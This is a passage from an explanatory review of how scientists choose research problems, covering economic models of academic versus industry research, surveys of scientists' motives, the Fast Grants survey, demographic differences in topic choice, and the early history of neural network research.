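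Aghion and colleagues give several reasons why the measured gap may be too small. The gap comes from scientists who were willing to consider both kinds of job, and some others would not join a company at any salary. Companies also have to pay the managers who direct the work. And if scientists who are free to choose their problems open up valuable new lines of research, even a small difference in wages can have large effects. These points are reasonable, but nobody has measured most of these quantities, so the model explains how universities could be better for early research without establishing that they are.

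### Which scientists would give up publishing?

An average pay cut can hide large differences in how much pay people would give up to publish. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs, to see how they weighed company jobs that allowed publishing against better-paid ones that didn't. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay.

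Candidates wanted more money to give up publishing if they cared about peer recognition or contributing to society, and less if they cared about money. Those who considered themselves very able, or had trained at leading institutions, also wanted more. They cost more to hire even when the job allowed publishing, so a company can't count on getting the best scientists cheaply by letting them publish. *The Price of Silence*, a 2011 conference paper based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, adds that those who valued publications mainly for their careers wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance knowledge, which makes sense because money can more easily replace a career benefit.

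Like Stern's measure, this is a price for being allowed to publish, which is separate from being allowed to choose one's problem. A company could let a chemist publish everything about a project that her manager picked, or let her choose the project but require her to keep the results secret. A survey would have to vary these two freedoms separately to test the model's assumption directly.

*A revealed preference analysis of PhD students' choices over employment outcomes* infers preferences from changes in the number of people who graduate each year, rather than from hypothetical questions. In a large cohort, more graduates compete for the most popular jobs, so a smaller share gets them. The study found that PhD graduates of two major European universities valued highly ranked universities and research-intensive companies equally. They may not care much about academic freedom, or the companies'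 higher pay may make up for the loss of it, as the model assumes. The study ranks whole jobs, so it can't separate these explanations.

### Do employers change scientists or attract different ones?

Scientists choose employers partly because of what they want to study, but in the model any scientist could work for either employer. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work close to application. A company chemist who spends her time improving a drug might therefore have chosen the same problem at a university.

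In the worked case, suppose a company selected only scientists who would freely choose the useful project 90% of the time. It would have to pay only 1.75, and at the fourth-to-last stage it could expect to gain about 3.0 instead of losing 1.25. A university with the same scientists could expect about 3.2, so the employer hardly matters when scientists already want to do what a company would tell them to do.

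Differences in scientists' ability also complicate comparisons between universities and companies. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012) found that abler scientists tended to go into basic research within universities, but not within companies. If academic papers are more original than company papers, this may be partly because more of the ablest scientists at universities work on basic questions.

A better comparison would follow scientists who had to change employers for reasons unrelated to their interests, such as a company closing an entire research laboratory. These scientists would still choose where to go next, so researchers would need to include everyone from the laboratory, not just those who found university jobs.

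### When companies pay for academic research

A company can also influence academics without employing them. Mark Cooper examined this influence in "Commercialization of the University and Problem Choice by Academic Biological Scientists" (2009). "Research Choice and Finance in University Bioscience" (2009), based on a national survey of US university bioscientists, found that public money encouraged more basic work and private money more applied work. The analysis allowed for influence in the other direction, since biologists who already do applied work will find it easier to attract a company, but a survey can only partly separate the two effects.

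Commercial rewards may not reach enough academics to change the direction of a whole field. In *Patenting, commercialization, and US academic research in the 21st century*, Barham and Foltz (2007) used a large survey of life scientists to examine whether patenting was displacing other research. They emphasised how resilient federally funded basic science had been. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where both economists worked, reported that 90% of the more than 1,800 respondents held one patent or none. However, a professor who advises a company or takes its grants may change research problems without patenting anything.

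In theory, the prospect of commercial income could even make research more basic. *Commercial Incentives in Academia* (Banal-Estañol and Macho-Stadler, 2007) models academics who divide their time between finding new ideas and developing the ones they have. Commercial rewards lead them to spend less time on research, but may also lead them to choose more basic projects, because these are more likely to produce the breakthroughs that earn the most. The bioscience survey, however, suggests the opposite.

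In "Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More" (2010), James Evans argued that company money also changes how academics relate to theory. His premise is that universities reward scientists for refining a theory, while companies care little about theory as long as something works. As AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarises the argument, this indifference pushes academics with industry ties towards exploration, novelty and speculation. Evans tested it on research with *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory species. He found that company partnerships drew high-status academics from confirming theories towards more speculative work, while government funding supported research on already well-connected subjects.

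Aghion and colleagues' prediction that companies narrow research applies to a company that owns an idea and directs its employees. Evans studied academics who kept control of their work and had a sponsor with different interests, so his result does not necessarily contradict that prediction. His result is also compatible with the bioscience survey. A plant biologist with public money could do more basic research and stay closer to established theory, while a colleague with company money tries many genes to find ones that make a crop resist drought.

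Companies may also look for academics who already do speculative work, or high-status academics may turn to companies to try something a government panel would reject. In either case, the partnership would make the work possible without changing what the scientist wanted to do.

### How free are universities, and how strict are companies?

Academics have less freedom than the model assumes. Postdocs often have to take up their laboratory's topic, and professors need grants from reviewers who may dislike unusual proposals. Aghion and colleagues allow for some pressure of this kind by adding rewards, such as prizes and recognition for highly cited work, that encourage academics to pursue useful projects. They find that mild rewards can help, because scientists who only slightly prefer another project will switch, while those who strongly prefer it can still pursue it. Rewards large enough to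 make everyone switch would cost more than having a company direct the work.

Suppose, in the worked case, that half of the scientists who would rather do something else need only 1 as compensation and the other half need 14, so the average is still 7.5. If a university offers a reward of 1 for the useful project, the share of scientists who choose it rises from 60% to 80%, and the average cost per scientist rises from 1 to 1.2. The university can then expect 6.4 at the third-to-last stage, more than the company's 5.5. This works only if the rewards favour useful projects. Aghion and colleagues raise the possibility that rewards based on citations create fads instead, which would make academic scientists less free but no more useful.

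Companies often allow more freedom than the model assumes. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research, and explain this by the effort a manager needs to find out which project is useful. In their worked example, ensuring that a scientist pursues the useful project adds 20 to the expected value of the last stage but only 1.1 to that of the fourth to last, so a manager has little reason to interfere early on. The model therefore predicts that companies become stricter as a project approaches the market.

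Companies carried out more than 22% of US basic research between 1993 and 1997, according to a National Science Foundation survey that Aghion and colleagues cite. They argue that universities still have an advantage, because a company sets the wage before its manager decides how much to interfere, and may then interfere more than it should. But they consider each stage separately, which leaves out a reason for companies to keep a promise not to interfere. A company that hires scientists every year and becomes known for taking over their projects will have to pay the next ones more.

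## What reasons do scientists give for their choices?

Researchers have asked scientists for decades what they want, and economists have also tried to infer it from the jobs scientists accept, including how much pay they give up for freedom. When asked, scientists usually mention interest or curiosity, but the surveys have covered quite different questions: what matters in a job, what matters when choosing problems in general, or how one particular project began. A chemist could truthfully answer "intellectual challenge" to the first question, "funding" to the second and "my supervisor suggested it" to the third.

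### What scientists want from a job

Studies of the taste for science measure what people want from a job. In their survey of more than 400 doctoral students, Roach and Sauermann counted an interest in basic research as part of this taste, along with a desire for freedom and recognition. But we can't predict which problems someone will choose just from knowing that they have a strong taste for science. For example, a biologist who insists on freedom may use it to study the same protein for 30 years.

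The taste can change during training. The same two researchers surveyed 854 doctoral students at 39 US universities in 2010 and again in 2013. According to BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia*, 80% were interested in an academic research career in 2010, but only 55% still were in 2013. Part of the decline reflected changes in what students wanted, including how much they valued the freedom to choose projects. Expectations about the academic job market didn't explain the decline. Inside Higher Ed reports that the question about freedom concerned "an ideal job", so students weren't describing how they had chosen their own projects.

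*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) examined whether scientists who want different things from a job also produce different amounts. It studied 1,707 scientists and engineers who did research and development in companies, using a US government survey of people with doctorates. Respondents rated the importance of seven features of a job from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge had the highest average rating (3.75), followed by independence (3.56) and salary (3.49). Contribution to society had the lowest (3.25).

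Scientists who cared more about challenge, independence or money had applied for more patents, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to have applied for fewer. People who worked longer hours also had more patents, but this did not explain the differences between motives, which remained among people who worked the same hours. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that motives affect what people do with their time, such as which projects they take on or how widely they search for solutions.

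Choice of project is one possible explanation, but the study measured patents, not projects. Causation may also run the other way, because people who have invented a lot may come to enjoy challenges and expect independence. An average of 3.75 means that at least three-quarters of respondents gave challenge the highest rating, so the result for that motive depends on how the minority who rated it lower differed from the rest.

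### What scientists say they look for in a problem

For "Perceived Criteria for Research Problem Choice in the Agricultural Sciences" (1983), the sociologists Lawrence Busch, William Lacy and Carolyn Sachs surveyed a random sample of scientists with projects in a US register of agricultural research, and 1,431 (76%) replied. The respondents rated 21 criteria for choosing research problems from 1 (not important) to 7 (very important).

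| Rank | Criterion | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enjoying this kind of research | 5.86 |
| 2 | Importance to society | 5.59 |
| 3 | Available research facilities | 5.24 |
| 6 | Chance of publication in professional journals | 4.89 |
| 9 | Funding | 4.75 |
| 15 | Currently a "hot" topic | 3.84 |

A scientist can consider enjoyment more important than funding and still choose between the available projects on the basis of funding. Suppose a soil scientist is considering three projects and would enjoy them all, but can get funding for only one. She may sincerely rate enjoyment above funding, because she would never take up a project she disliked, but she chooses this project because it is funded. An interviewer would have to ask about the projects she turned down to find out what decided her choice.

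Some of the ratings also seem to reflect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The chance of publication ranked sixth and colleagues' approval only 18th, although colleagues decide what professional journals publish. Scientists may have found it easier to admit that they wanted to publish than that they wanted approval. Or they may have taken approval to mean the opinion of people in their own department, and thought of publication as a normal part of the job.

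"Importance to society" is similarly hard to interpret. Scientists who rated it highly tended to rate clear empirical results and the marketability of the final product highly too. They were less enthusiastic about community improvement and higher living standards as research goals. Many scientists apparently wanted to be useful but preferred to decide for themselves what would be useful. The scientists ranked their own assessment of clients' needs seventh, well above clients' actual demands (13th) and feedback from the advisers who work with farmers (20th).

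Ratings of enjoyment did not differ significantly between disciplines, but ratings of 15 other criteria did. Animal scientists gave facilities an average rating of 5.8 and agricultural economists gave them 3.5, which makes sense because the economists did about three-quarters of their research in an office. Horticulturists gave clients' needs 5.8, while scientists in basic fields such as biochemistry and genetics gave them 3.2. Enjoyment is the reason scientists give most often, but it is of little use for predicting what they will study, because a horticulturist and a biochemist may enjoy very different things.

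Scientists in companies can also claim to serve the public. Welsh and Glenna, in *Choice of Research Priorities by Public and Private Sector Scientists*, compared the ratings of 30 agricultural scientists and research managers, ten each from government, universities and industry. On a seven-point scale, university scientists rated scientific curiosity at 6.0 and product marketability at 3.7, while industry scientists rated them at 4.2 and 6.9. But industry scientists rated contributing to the public good at 5.5, slightly higher than university scientists (5.1), a difference that could easily be chance in such small groups. The ratings also depend on what people mean by the public good. One person in industry described it as making products that create jobs and value for society, while university scientists mentioned basic research and education.

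A list of criteria can also leave out important reasons. The 21 that the agricultural scientists rated did not include salary, promotion or tenure, so they could not say that these mattered most. In *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*, Nelson (2024) collected possible criteria from scholarly and popular writing, then surveyed 409 researchers who had published in leading journals of public administration and public policy. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping questions that people tend to answer alike, he found three motives: personal gain, societal importance and intellectual interest.

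These motives are separate, so a researcher can score high on all three, and factor analysis does not show which one a researcher follows when they conflict. Nelson concluded that the motives did not neatly match the criteria that philosophers and policy scholars think scientists should use. He argued that those criteria will affect researchers' choices only if someone translates them into terms that appeal to researchers' own interests. For example, a government that wants more research on a neglected public service might have to make the subject intellectually interesting or good for a career, as well as explain why it matters. Nelson's respondents study public affairs, so societal importance may matter more to them than to, say, mathematicians.

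### How particular projects began

Scientists find it harder to answer with a general statement of ideals when they are asked about one project. For *Choosing What to Study*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Weschenfelder (2025) asked 18 assistant, associate and full professors in the social sciences to describe a current project and what had influenced their decision to do it. Before that, they filled in questionnaires about their general motives and values.

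Several professors emphasised curiosity. None described academic recognition as their main motive, but some considered it necessary for a career, and one recalled having to stay close to mainstream research when young. One professor said of a topic, "I just got sucked into it," but was also planning to publish a book with one of two prestigious presses because that would help with promotion. A researcher can choose a subject out of curiosity and still decide the form of the work with their career in mind.

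Doctoral mentors influenced some professors' ideas, and often also how they treated people or how independently they worked. One professor said a mentor's encouragement gave them the courage to try something, while another professor made "a clean start after the PhD". Some had little choice of topic at first. One was "forced into this topic" early on, but later found a way to use what they had learned in research they liked.

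A scientist could also give several reasons for the same choice. One professor said they wanted to do work like that of senior researchers they admired, and that the project was the one most closely related to the job they had been hired to do. A survey that allowed only one answer would have missed one of these reasons.

Weschenfelder also asked the professors about the intention–behaviour gap, the difference between what people mean to do and what they do. They described various gaps between the research they wanted to do and the research they did, and blamed lack of time, limited funding and institutional incentives. Career stage affected how much freedom they had and how much risk they took. Because Weschenfelder relied on the professors' reflections rather than comparing the questionnaires with the projects, the interviews are good evidence that scientists notice such a gap, but not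 of how large it is. She notes that the professors may have adjusted their answers because the interviewer was a student.

Junior researchers tend to give different reasons. Mosyjowski, Daly and Peters, in *Drivers of Research Topic Selection for Engineering Doctoral Students*, interviewed 53 students at 19 US universities about how they chose their projects and how much choice they had. Most gave some extrinsic reason, meaning one separate from interest in the work itself, and funding played a major part. Many of those who gave intrinsic reasons had extensive earlier work experience that informed their choice of topic. About half the students had spent at least five years out of education before starting their doctorates, more than one would expect in an ordinary engineering department. The sample therefore probably makes intrinsic reasons look more common than they are.

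Scientists may become freer to follow their curiosity as they advance, but the difference between professors' and students' answers could have other causes. Professors have a reputation for independence to protect, and may be less willing than students to say that they took a project for the money. The Leiden professors were also social scientists, who usually need less equipment than engineers.

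### Who answers?

Weschenfelder invited 93 professors, drawn at random from a list of 251, and 18 took part. People who like thinking about how they choose their research are probably more likely to spend an hour discussing it with a student. If a proportion *r* of the people invited respond, and a proportion *s* of those give a certain answer, the proportion of everyone invited who would give it lies between

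*rs* and *rs* + (1 − *r*).

Suppose 80% of respondents say that curiosity mattered most. With the 76% response rate of the agricultural survey, the proportion among everyone surveyed, including those who didn't respond, would be between 61% and 85%. With the 19% rate of the Leiden study, it could be anywhere from 15% to 96%. This uncertainty matters less for Weschenfelder's study, because she wanted to describe the kinds of reasons professors give, not count them. A high response rate doesn't make the answers more candid. If most scientists overstate their curiosity, the results will be skewed even if all of them respond.

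### Why avoid a topic?

Most surveys cover projects that scientists took up. Researchers who surveyed management scholars also asked why people avoid or abandon a subject. They emailed five questions to 40 scholars who had published major work on organisational decline, or how firms deteriorate and fail. The subject seems important, but relatively few people work on it.

Scholars avoided the subject mostly for external reasons, including worries about tenure and promotion and the difficulty of doing the research. They also mentioned that negative themes are unattractive. Those who stayed with the subject usually did so out of interest, while those who left had either found something more interesting or responded to outside pressure.

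This fits the idea that careers discourage some kinds of research. However, everyone who received the questions had published on organisational decline, so their explanations of why people never take it up must have been largely about others. It is flattering to believe that one studies a difficult subject out of interest and that others avoid it for their careers. Scholars who considered the subject and decided against it could have confirmed this, but they are hard to find because they never published on it.

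### Answers given after the fact

The sociologist DiMaggio (2018), in *Four Mechanisms for Finding (and Being Found by) Research Problems*, tried to limit the distortions of memory by working from a list of 96 of his own publications. He sorted them by how he had come to each problem:

- experiential: life presented a puzzle that he wanted to explain (5.3%)
- semi-stochastic: the problem grew out of his previous project but had no longer history (45.6%)
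- stochastic: the problem came out of the blue, often from someone else (32.2%)
- crescive: the problem had nagged at him until he could no longer avoid it (6.3%)

The published percentages add up to only about 89%, but the pattern is clear. He says he would speak of choice only for the crescive problems. He also estimates that about 40% of his publications would probably not exist if nobody had invited him to write them.

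DiMaggio then compared his publications' citation counts, allowing for age and subject. Publications on crescive problems received more citations than those on problems that came out of the blue. Those that followed from his previous project did not, and invited ones received fewer than the rest. This appears to support working on what one finds important, but only about six publications were crescive. They include his most cited paper, "The Iron Cage Revisited", written with Walter Powell, on why organisations with unusual missions end up resembling ordinary bureaucracies.

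DiMaggio also classified the publications when he already knew which had succeeded. He decided not to rate his satisfaction with each one, partly because knowing the citation counts might have influenced his ratings. That knowledge could also have influenced his memory of which problems had bothered him for years, since a long struggle is easier to remember if it ended in a famous paper than if it ended in an obscure one. He warns that people are very good at inventing coherent explanations of their own behaviour, and he gives two accounts of why he became a sociologist that he considers equally plausible. One begins with a job researching country music in Nashville, the other with observing a class of ten-year-olds in Pennsylvania.

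Even if a scientist accurately remembers being interested in a problem, that interest may not explain why they started working on it. Early in his career, DiMaggio worked on a study of arts audiences for a US government agency, which also wanted to know why arts organisations researched their audiences and what they did with the results. Answering these questions led him to organisation theory, which had interested him little before and which he then worked on for the rest of his career. If he had answered a survey ten years later, he could truthfully have said that he studied organisations because they interested him, although the interest had come from a project he took on for another reason.

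## Do scientists' accounts of following taste match what they do?

DiMaggio's interest in organisations was real, but it began with a project that a government agency wanted. The same may be true of many scientists. In surveys, scientists say they follow their interests, while studies of tools, grants and careers find that outside conditions affect what they study. In their review, Xiang and colleagues are similarly unsure whether scientists broadly choose the topics that bring the greatest rewards, or whether their choices depend more on social context, identity and earlier work.

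### What each explanation predicts

To compare the explanations, imagine a scientist who gives every problem open to her a score,

interest + *λ* × reward,

and works on the one with the highest score. Reward covers money, publications and job security, and *λ* is the weight she gives it. There are three possibilities:

- Taste governs: *λ* is close to zero and nearly every problem is open to her.
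- Incentives govern: *λ* is so large that differences in interest hardly matter.
- Taste governs within limits: *λ* is close to zero, but problems that would cost her the laboratory or the job are closed to her, so she picks the most interesting of the rest.

| What happens | If taste governs | If incentives govern | If taste governs within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another topic starts to pay somewhat better | She stays | She moves | She stays |
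| A freer job pays less | She takes it | She refuses it | She takes it |
| Her topic loses all its funding | She continues as best she can | She moves to the best-rewarded topic | She moves to the most interesting topic still open |
| Her existing money becomes free of conditions | Nothing changes | She moves only if another topic now brings more reward | She moves to a more interesting topic that was closed before |

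A scientist who ignores a slightly larger grant, or accepts lower pay for freedom, could be following her taste only within limits or without any. To tell which, we need to know what she does when it becomes possible, or stops being possible, to work on a problem.

### Evidence that the preferences are real

Several findings suggest that scientists don't choose problems for the rewards alone. Myers estimated that getting scientists to make even a small change of topic would take a fourfold increase in expected funding, and the effect of the targeted funding calls he studied faded within about five years. In Stern's study, employers offered the same biologist lower pay for jobs with more scientific freedom, which suggests that biologists value that freedom.

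However, part of Myers's price covers equipment and retraining, which a scientist with no preferences would also need. The fading effect is ambiguous too. Winners' and losers' publications became about equally close to the topic of the call, which could be because the winners went back to their old work or because the losers found other money and caught up. Even if the winners did go back, they may have done so because their skills and reputation were worth most there. The pay gap is less open to this objection, but it partly reflects the freedom to publish. These findings make it hard to believe that money alone decides what scientists study, but they don't show that scientists study what they would most like to.

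### The Fast Grants survey

The most striking evidence that many are not comes from a survey of scientists who received Fast Grants. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started this programme in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research within days. They raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants that year. They reported the results of their survey in a 2021 essay, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, in the online magazine Future.

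78% of respondents said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. With that freedom, 81% said their research would become more ambitious, 62% said they would work outside their usual field, and 44% said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely. Cowen and his colleagues concluded that the funding system pushes scientists into incremental work that they don't themselves prefer.

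If the answers are accurate, they are strong evidence against the view that taste governs without limits, because if it were true, these scientists would already be doing what they liked. The answers fit well with the view that taste governs within limits. They could also fit the view that incentives govern, because a scientist who wants fame might use unrestricted funding to attempt a discovery that reviewers consider too risky.

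What the answers mean depends on the exact question. The essay describes it as asking about existing funding without constraints, while *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021), a news article in *Nature*, describes it as asking about "unconstrained, permanent funding". Permanence would matter a great deal, because a scientist whose grant loses its conditions still has to impress reviewers when it runs out, but one with permanent funding never has to apply again. She would also have more time for research, since 57% of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

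*Nature* reports that 81 people answered this question. If Cowen and his colleagues asked all the holders of about 260 grants, roughly 31% replied. By the non-response formula used for the Leiden interviews, somewhere between 24% and 93% of all recipients would then change their research a lot. Recipients who were frustrated with ordinary funders may well have been the most eager to reply.

The recipients were also an unusual group. To be eligible, they had to run their own laboratories or research programmes and already be working on COVID-19. Many were at leading universities, and many had little or no other funding when they applied. In early 2020, leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could use existing grants to study the new virus. Someone who has just been through this is likely to have stronger feelings about conditions on grants than a mathematician who needs only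 a salary and a library.

In the same survey, about two-thirds of recipients said their COVID-19 work would not have happened without the Fast Grant, but Cowen and his colleagues concede that most might eventually have found the money elsewhere. If recipients overestimated the grant's effect, they could also have misjudged the effect of a freedom they had never had.

The answers about ambition are the least informative, because few scientists would want to say that more freedom wouldn't make them more ambitious. The 62% who would leave their usual field gave a more specific answer, and it most needs explaining if scientists already follow their taste.

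### Why did the grant experiment find so little?

In Myers and Tham's experiment with hypothetical grants, by contrast, realistic changes in a grant's length or size shifted professors' choices of strategy by only one or two percentage points. But professors could use every grant in the experiment for any project they liked, so Myers and Tham measured the effect of more money or time on people who already had that freedom. The Fast Grants survey was about freedom itself. Both results could therefore be right if the conditions attached to money and the need to win the next grant are what hold scientists back.

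Myers and Tham's experiment has the stronger design because they randomly assigned the grants and compared the answers of different professors. A general tendency to exaggerate would affect all the groups and largely cancel out. In the Fast Grants survey, each scientist compared an imagined future with the present, so any exaggeration directly affected the result. A questionnaire could combine the two approaches by randomly assigning scientists to be told one of three things about their existing funding: that it had become free of conditions, that it had become permanent, or that it had grown by a fifth.

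Targeted calls can attract few scientists from outside a field even if 62% of these scientists would leave their own, because each call covers one topic and a scientist who wants to leave has particular topics in mind. Suppose each of the 62% finds one in 25 outside topics attractive. A call on one of those topics would then appeal to only about 2.5% of all scientists.

### Where does taste come from?

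Scientists who sincerely say they chose a problem out of interest may still not have explained how they became interested in it. They may have acquired the interest from their upbringing, their colleagues or the work available to them. Studies of race and gender provide some of the best evidence about how interests form, because they show that groups of scientists differ consistently in what they study.

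*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards to African-American/black scientists* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) examined 157,549 applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 2011 and 2015. The NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists. The researchers sorted the applications into 150 topics by their wording, and found that 37.5% of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics. These eight were largely about health disparities and work with patients, and six had award rates significantly below average.

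The NIH funded 28.7% of applications on smell but only 7.5% of those on ovaries and fertility. A scientist who cared only about winning grants would have good reason to avoid fertility. Those who apply anyway may care about the subject, but they may also lack the skills to switch topics or not know the odds.

Topic explains only part of the racial gap in funding. Reviewers' initial choice of which applications to discuss contributed most to the gap, and accounting for topic at this stage reduced the estimated disadvantage of Black applicants only from 8.6 to 8.2 percentage points. Among the applications discussed, it reduced their disadvantage in winning an award from 3.2 to 2.5 points, or about 21%. White applicants also did worse on the less favoured topics, but Black applicants did worse than white applicants on both favoured and less favoured topics.

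The title describes this as topic choice, but an application doesn't show how much choice the applicant had. About 34% of Black applicants worked at institutions in the lowest fifth for NIH funding, compared with 22% of white applicants. A scientist at such an institution may find it easier to interview patients than to equip a laboratory. She might become sincerely interested in health disparities partly because she was able to study them. Hoppe's team found that applicants of both races were more likely to resubmit a rejected proposal if it had scored better, so scientists do respond to the odds once they know them.

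Publications show similar differences across more fields. Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, studied 5.4 million articles published between 2008 and 2019 with first authors based in the United States. They estimated authors' gender from their first names and race from the racial makeup of people with each surname in the US census. If 70% of people with a surname are Black, an author with that name counts as 0.7 of a Black author. This method allows comparisons between groups without assigning a race to any individual, but it inevitably blurs some of the differences.

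Black social scientists were overrepresented in research on racial discrimination and African American culture, and Latino and Latina social scientists in research on immigration and political identity. Women were overrepresented in research on families, nursing, pregnancy and gender-based violence. White authors were spread more evenly across topics. Kozlowski and colleagues call this a "privilege of choice", meaning that race restricts minority scientists' topics more than white scientists' topics. They acknowledge, though, that one would expect the largest group to have the most even spread.

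Alternatively, minority scientists may be more likely to know first-hand about problems that others have neglected, and to want to study them. The publication records would look the same whether a sociologist had grown up wanting to study immigration or her supervisors had kept steering her towards it. The study has no causal model that could separate these explanations.

This uncertainty also affects an estimate of the research that has gone undone. Kozlowski and colleagues calculate that if authors over the past 40 years had matched the US population of 2010, there would have been 29% more articles on public health and 26% more on gender-based violence. The calculation, which they call coarse, assumes that the additional scientists would have chosen the same topics as existing members of their demographic groups. If supervisors and funders steered those members toward their topics, scientists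 with more freedom might have chosen quite different ones.

Even with data on grants, it is hard to separate scientists' taste from reviewers' selection. *A Double Bind* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,945 social scientists with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Women were concentrated in a few topics related to children, family, cognition and health, while men formed a larger share in most others. But everyone in the sample had won a grant, so the pattern reflects both what women and men wanted to study and what reviewers approved.

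Stronger evidence that scientists' surroundings affect their topics comes from 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women at different times between 1960 and 1990. Truffa and Wong (2024), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, used these differences in timing as a natural experiment. Historical accounts suggest that the universities changed mainly for financial reasons, as applications and student quality declined, rather than because of what professors wanted to study.

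Truffa and Wong found that three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44% more papers related to gender, mostly on female subjects or on differences between the sexes. The version of their study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 gives the same figure. Changes in the balance of men and women on the faculty accounted for only 6% of the increase. Researchers who had been there before the change, most of them men, increased their gender-related papers by 57% a year. Greater research spending in the relevant fields did not explain the shift.

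So scientists changed topic without anybody paying them to, which is hard to explain if incentives are mainly money. It also suggests that taste is less fixed than scientists' own accounts imply. But the change was small in absolute terms. Adding 79 women students led to about one more gender-related paper a year.

Some of the increase in gender-related papers may not have involved taste. In psychology, the increase was concentrated in experimental work, which often uses undergraduates as subjects. A psychologist who had tested memory only in men could now test it in both sexes and mention the comparison in the abstract. Truffa and Wong identified gender-related papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so this paper could count as gender-related even though the psychologist was still interested in memory. But they also found more courses on gender and more papers written with female colleagues.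 Teaching a new course or working with a new colleague could easily give someone a new interest.

### One scientist and four projects

Scientists can be right about their taste even if incentives strongly affect what they study. To take an invented example, a biologist without tenure is considering four projects.

| Project | Her interest (0–10) | Can she get funding? | Would she have results before her tenure decision? |
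|---|---|---|---|
| How a rare parasite hides from the immune system | 9 | No | Yes |
| Whether a popular theory of ageing is wrong | 8 | Yes | No |
| How a certain protein helps cells divide | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Which drugs act on a well-known cancer gene | 3 | Yes | Yes |

A biologist might want to study a parasite but find nobody to fund the work. She chooses cell division instead, and turns down a cancer project that would have been just as good for her career. If an interviewer asks why, she can truthfully say that cell division interests her and that she turned down the cancer project, but funding also shaped her choice.

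The scientist would stay with cell division if an economist doubled the money for the cancer project, and the economist might conclude that money hardly affects what scientists study. She would switch immediately if another economist offered her a grant for the parasite project, and that economist might conclude the opposite. In the Fast Grants survey, she would say that unrestricted funding would change her research a lot. In an experiment with hypothetical grants for any project, she would choose the parasite whether the grant was worth $1 million or $1.2 million, so the amount would seem to make no difference.

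How much she lost by following incentives depends on how interesting she found the projects she turned down. She chose cell division over the parasite project, which she had rated three points higher for interest. If she had rated the parasite and ageing projects at only 6.1 each, incentives would still have changed her topic, but she would hardly have minded.

Her ratings may also change. After five years on cell division, she may know enough about it to find it fascinating and rate it at 9, while her interest in parasites has faded. She would then say that unrestricted funding would change her research very little. Her survey answers would show that her work matches her taste, but not that funding had helped to form that taste.

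### Recording the projects that scientists turn down

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which projects scientists considered before they chose one. They could ask several hundred scientists to list the projects they are considering, rate their interest in each and estimate its chances of funding and publication. Other experts could estimate the chances independently, since scientists may understate the chances of projects they don't want to do. The researchers would then track every project on the lists, including those nobody started.

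If scientists choose by taste, they will usually start the project that interests them most, whatever its prospects. If they respond to incentives, they will start the one with the best prospects. If they follow taste within limits, differences in prospects will matter little among reasonably promising projects, but scientists will almost never start a project whose chance of funding falls below some minimum, however much it interests them.

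Funders already have some of the necessary records. Hoppe's team had access to unsuccessful NIH applications, and other researchers could check which of those projects the applicants later pursued without the grant. But these records include only projects that a scientist thought worth proposing, so a funder could also ask applicants, in confidence, what they would have proposed if no reviewer had to approve it.

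A funder could test the Fast Grants result directly by removing the conditions from a random selection of its current grants and comparing those holders' later work with that of its other grant holders. Fast Grants didn't provide such a test, because recipients could redirect their money in any plausible way, but only within COVID-19 research.

Even a complete list of the projects a scientist considered would leave out ideas that never occurred to them. A biologist who has learned that nobody funds research on rare parasites may have stopped thinking about them years ago. It would therefore help to start with new doctoral students, before they know which subjects attract money, and ask them to rate the same problems every two years. If their interest in well-funded problems rose more than their interest in equally familiar but poorly funded ones, this would suggest that incentives affect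 scientists' taste as well as the choices they make with it.

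## What drives problem choice in machine learning research?

Machine learning is a good field for comparing taste with incentives, because what it rewards changed abruptly in the middle of many researchers' careers. A machine-learning system finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One kind is the neural network, which learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Most of the field neglected neural networks for decades, then adopted them within a few years of a striking success in 2012. Researchers have studied what drew people to neural networks while they were unpopular and what happened to people who continued their earlier work after 2012.

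### Before neural networks were popular

In the 1960s, some highly respected AI researchers argued that the perceptron, the best-known neural network of the time, was fundamentally flawed. By the early 1970s, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. Interest revived in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade several thousand people worked on them.

The management scholars Koenraad Debackere and Michael Rappa surveyed this community in February 1990. They wrote to about 2,000 people in 35 countries who had published on neural networks in the previous two years. Of those the questionnaire reached, 720 people (38%) replied. Debackere and Rappa called the quarter who entered the field earliest "pioneers". Respondents rated ten possible influences on their decision to start, from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important).

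Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to funding, recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and other people's successes. *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field* reports that early entrants were less influenced by the research community even after adjustment for cohort and experience. In *Institutional variations in problem choice and persistence among scientists*, Debackere and Rappa (1994) found that academics showed the pioneers' characteristics more clearly than scientists in industry or government did.

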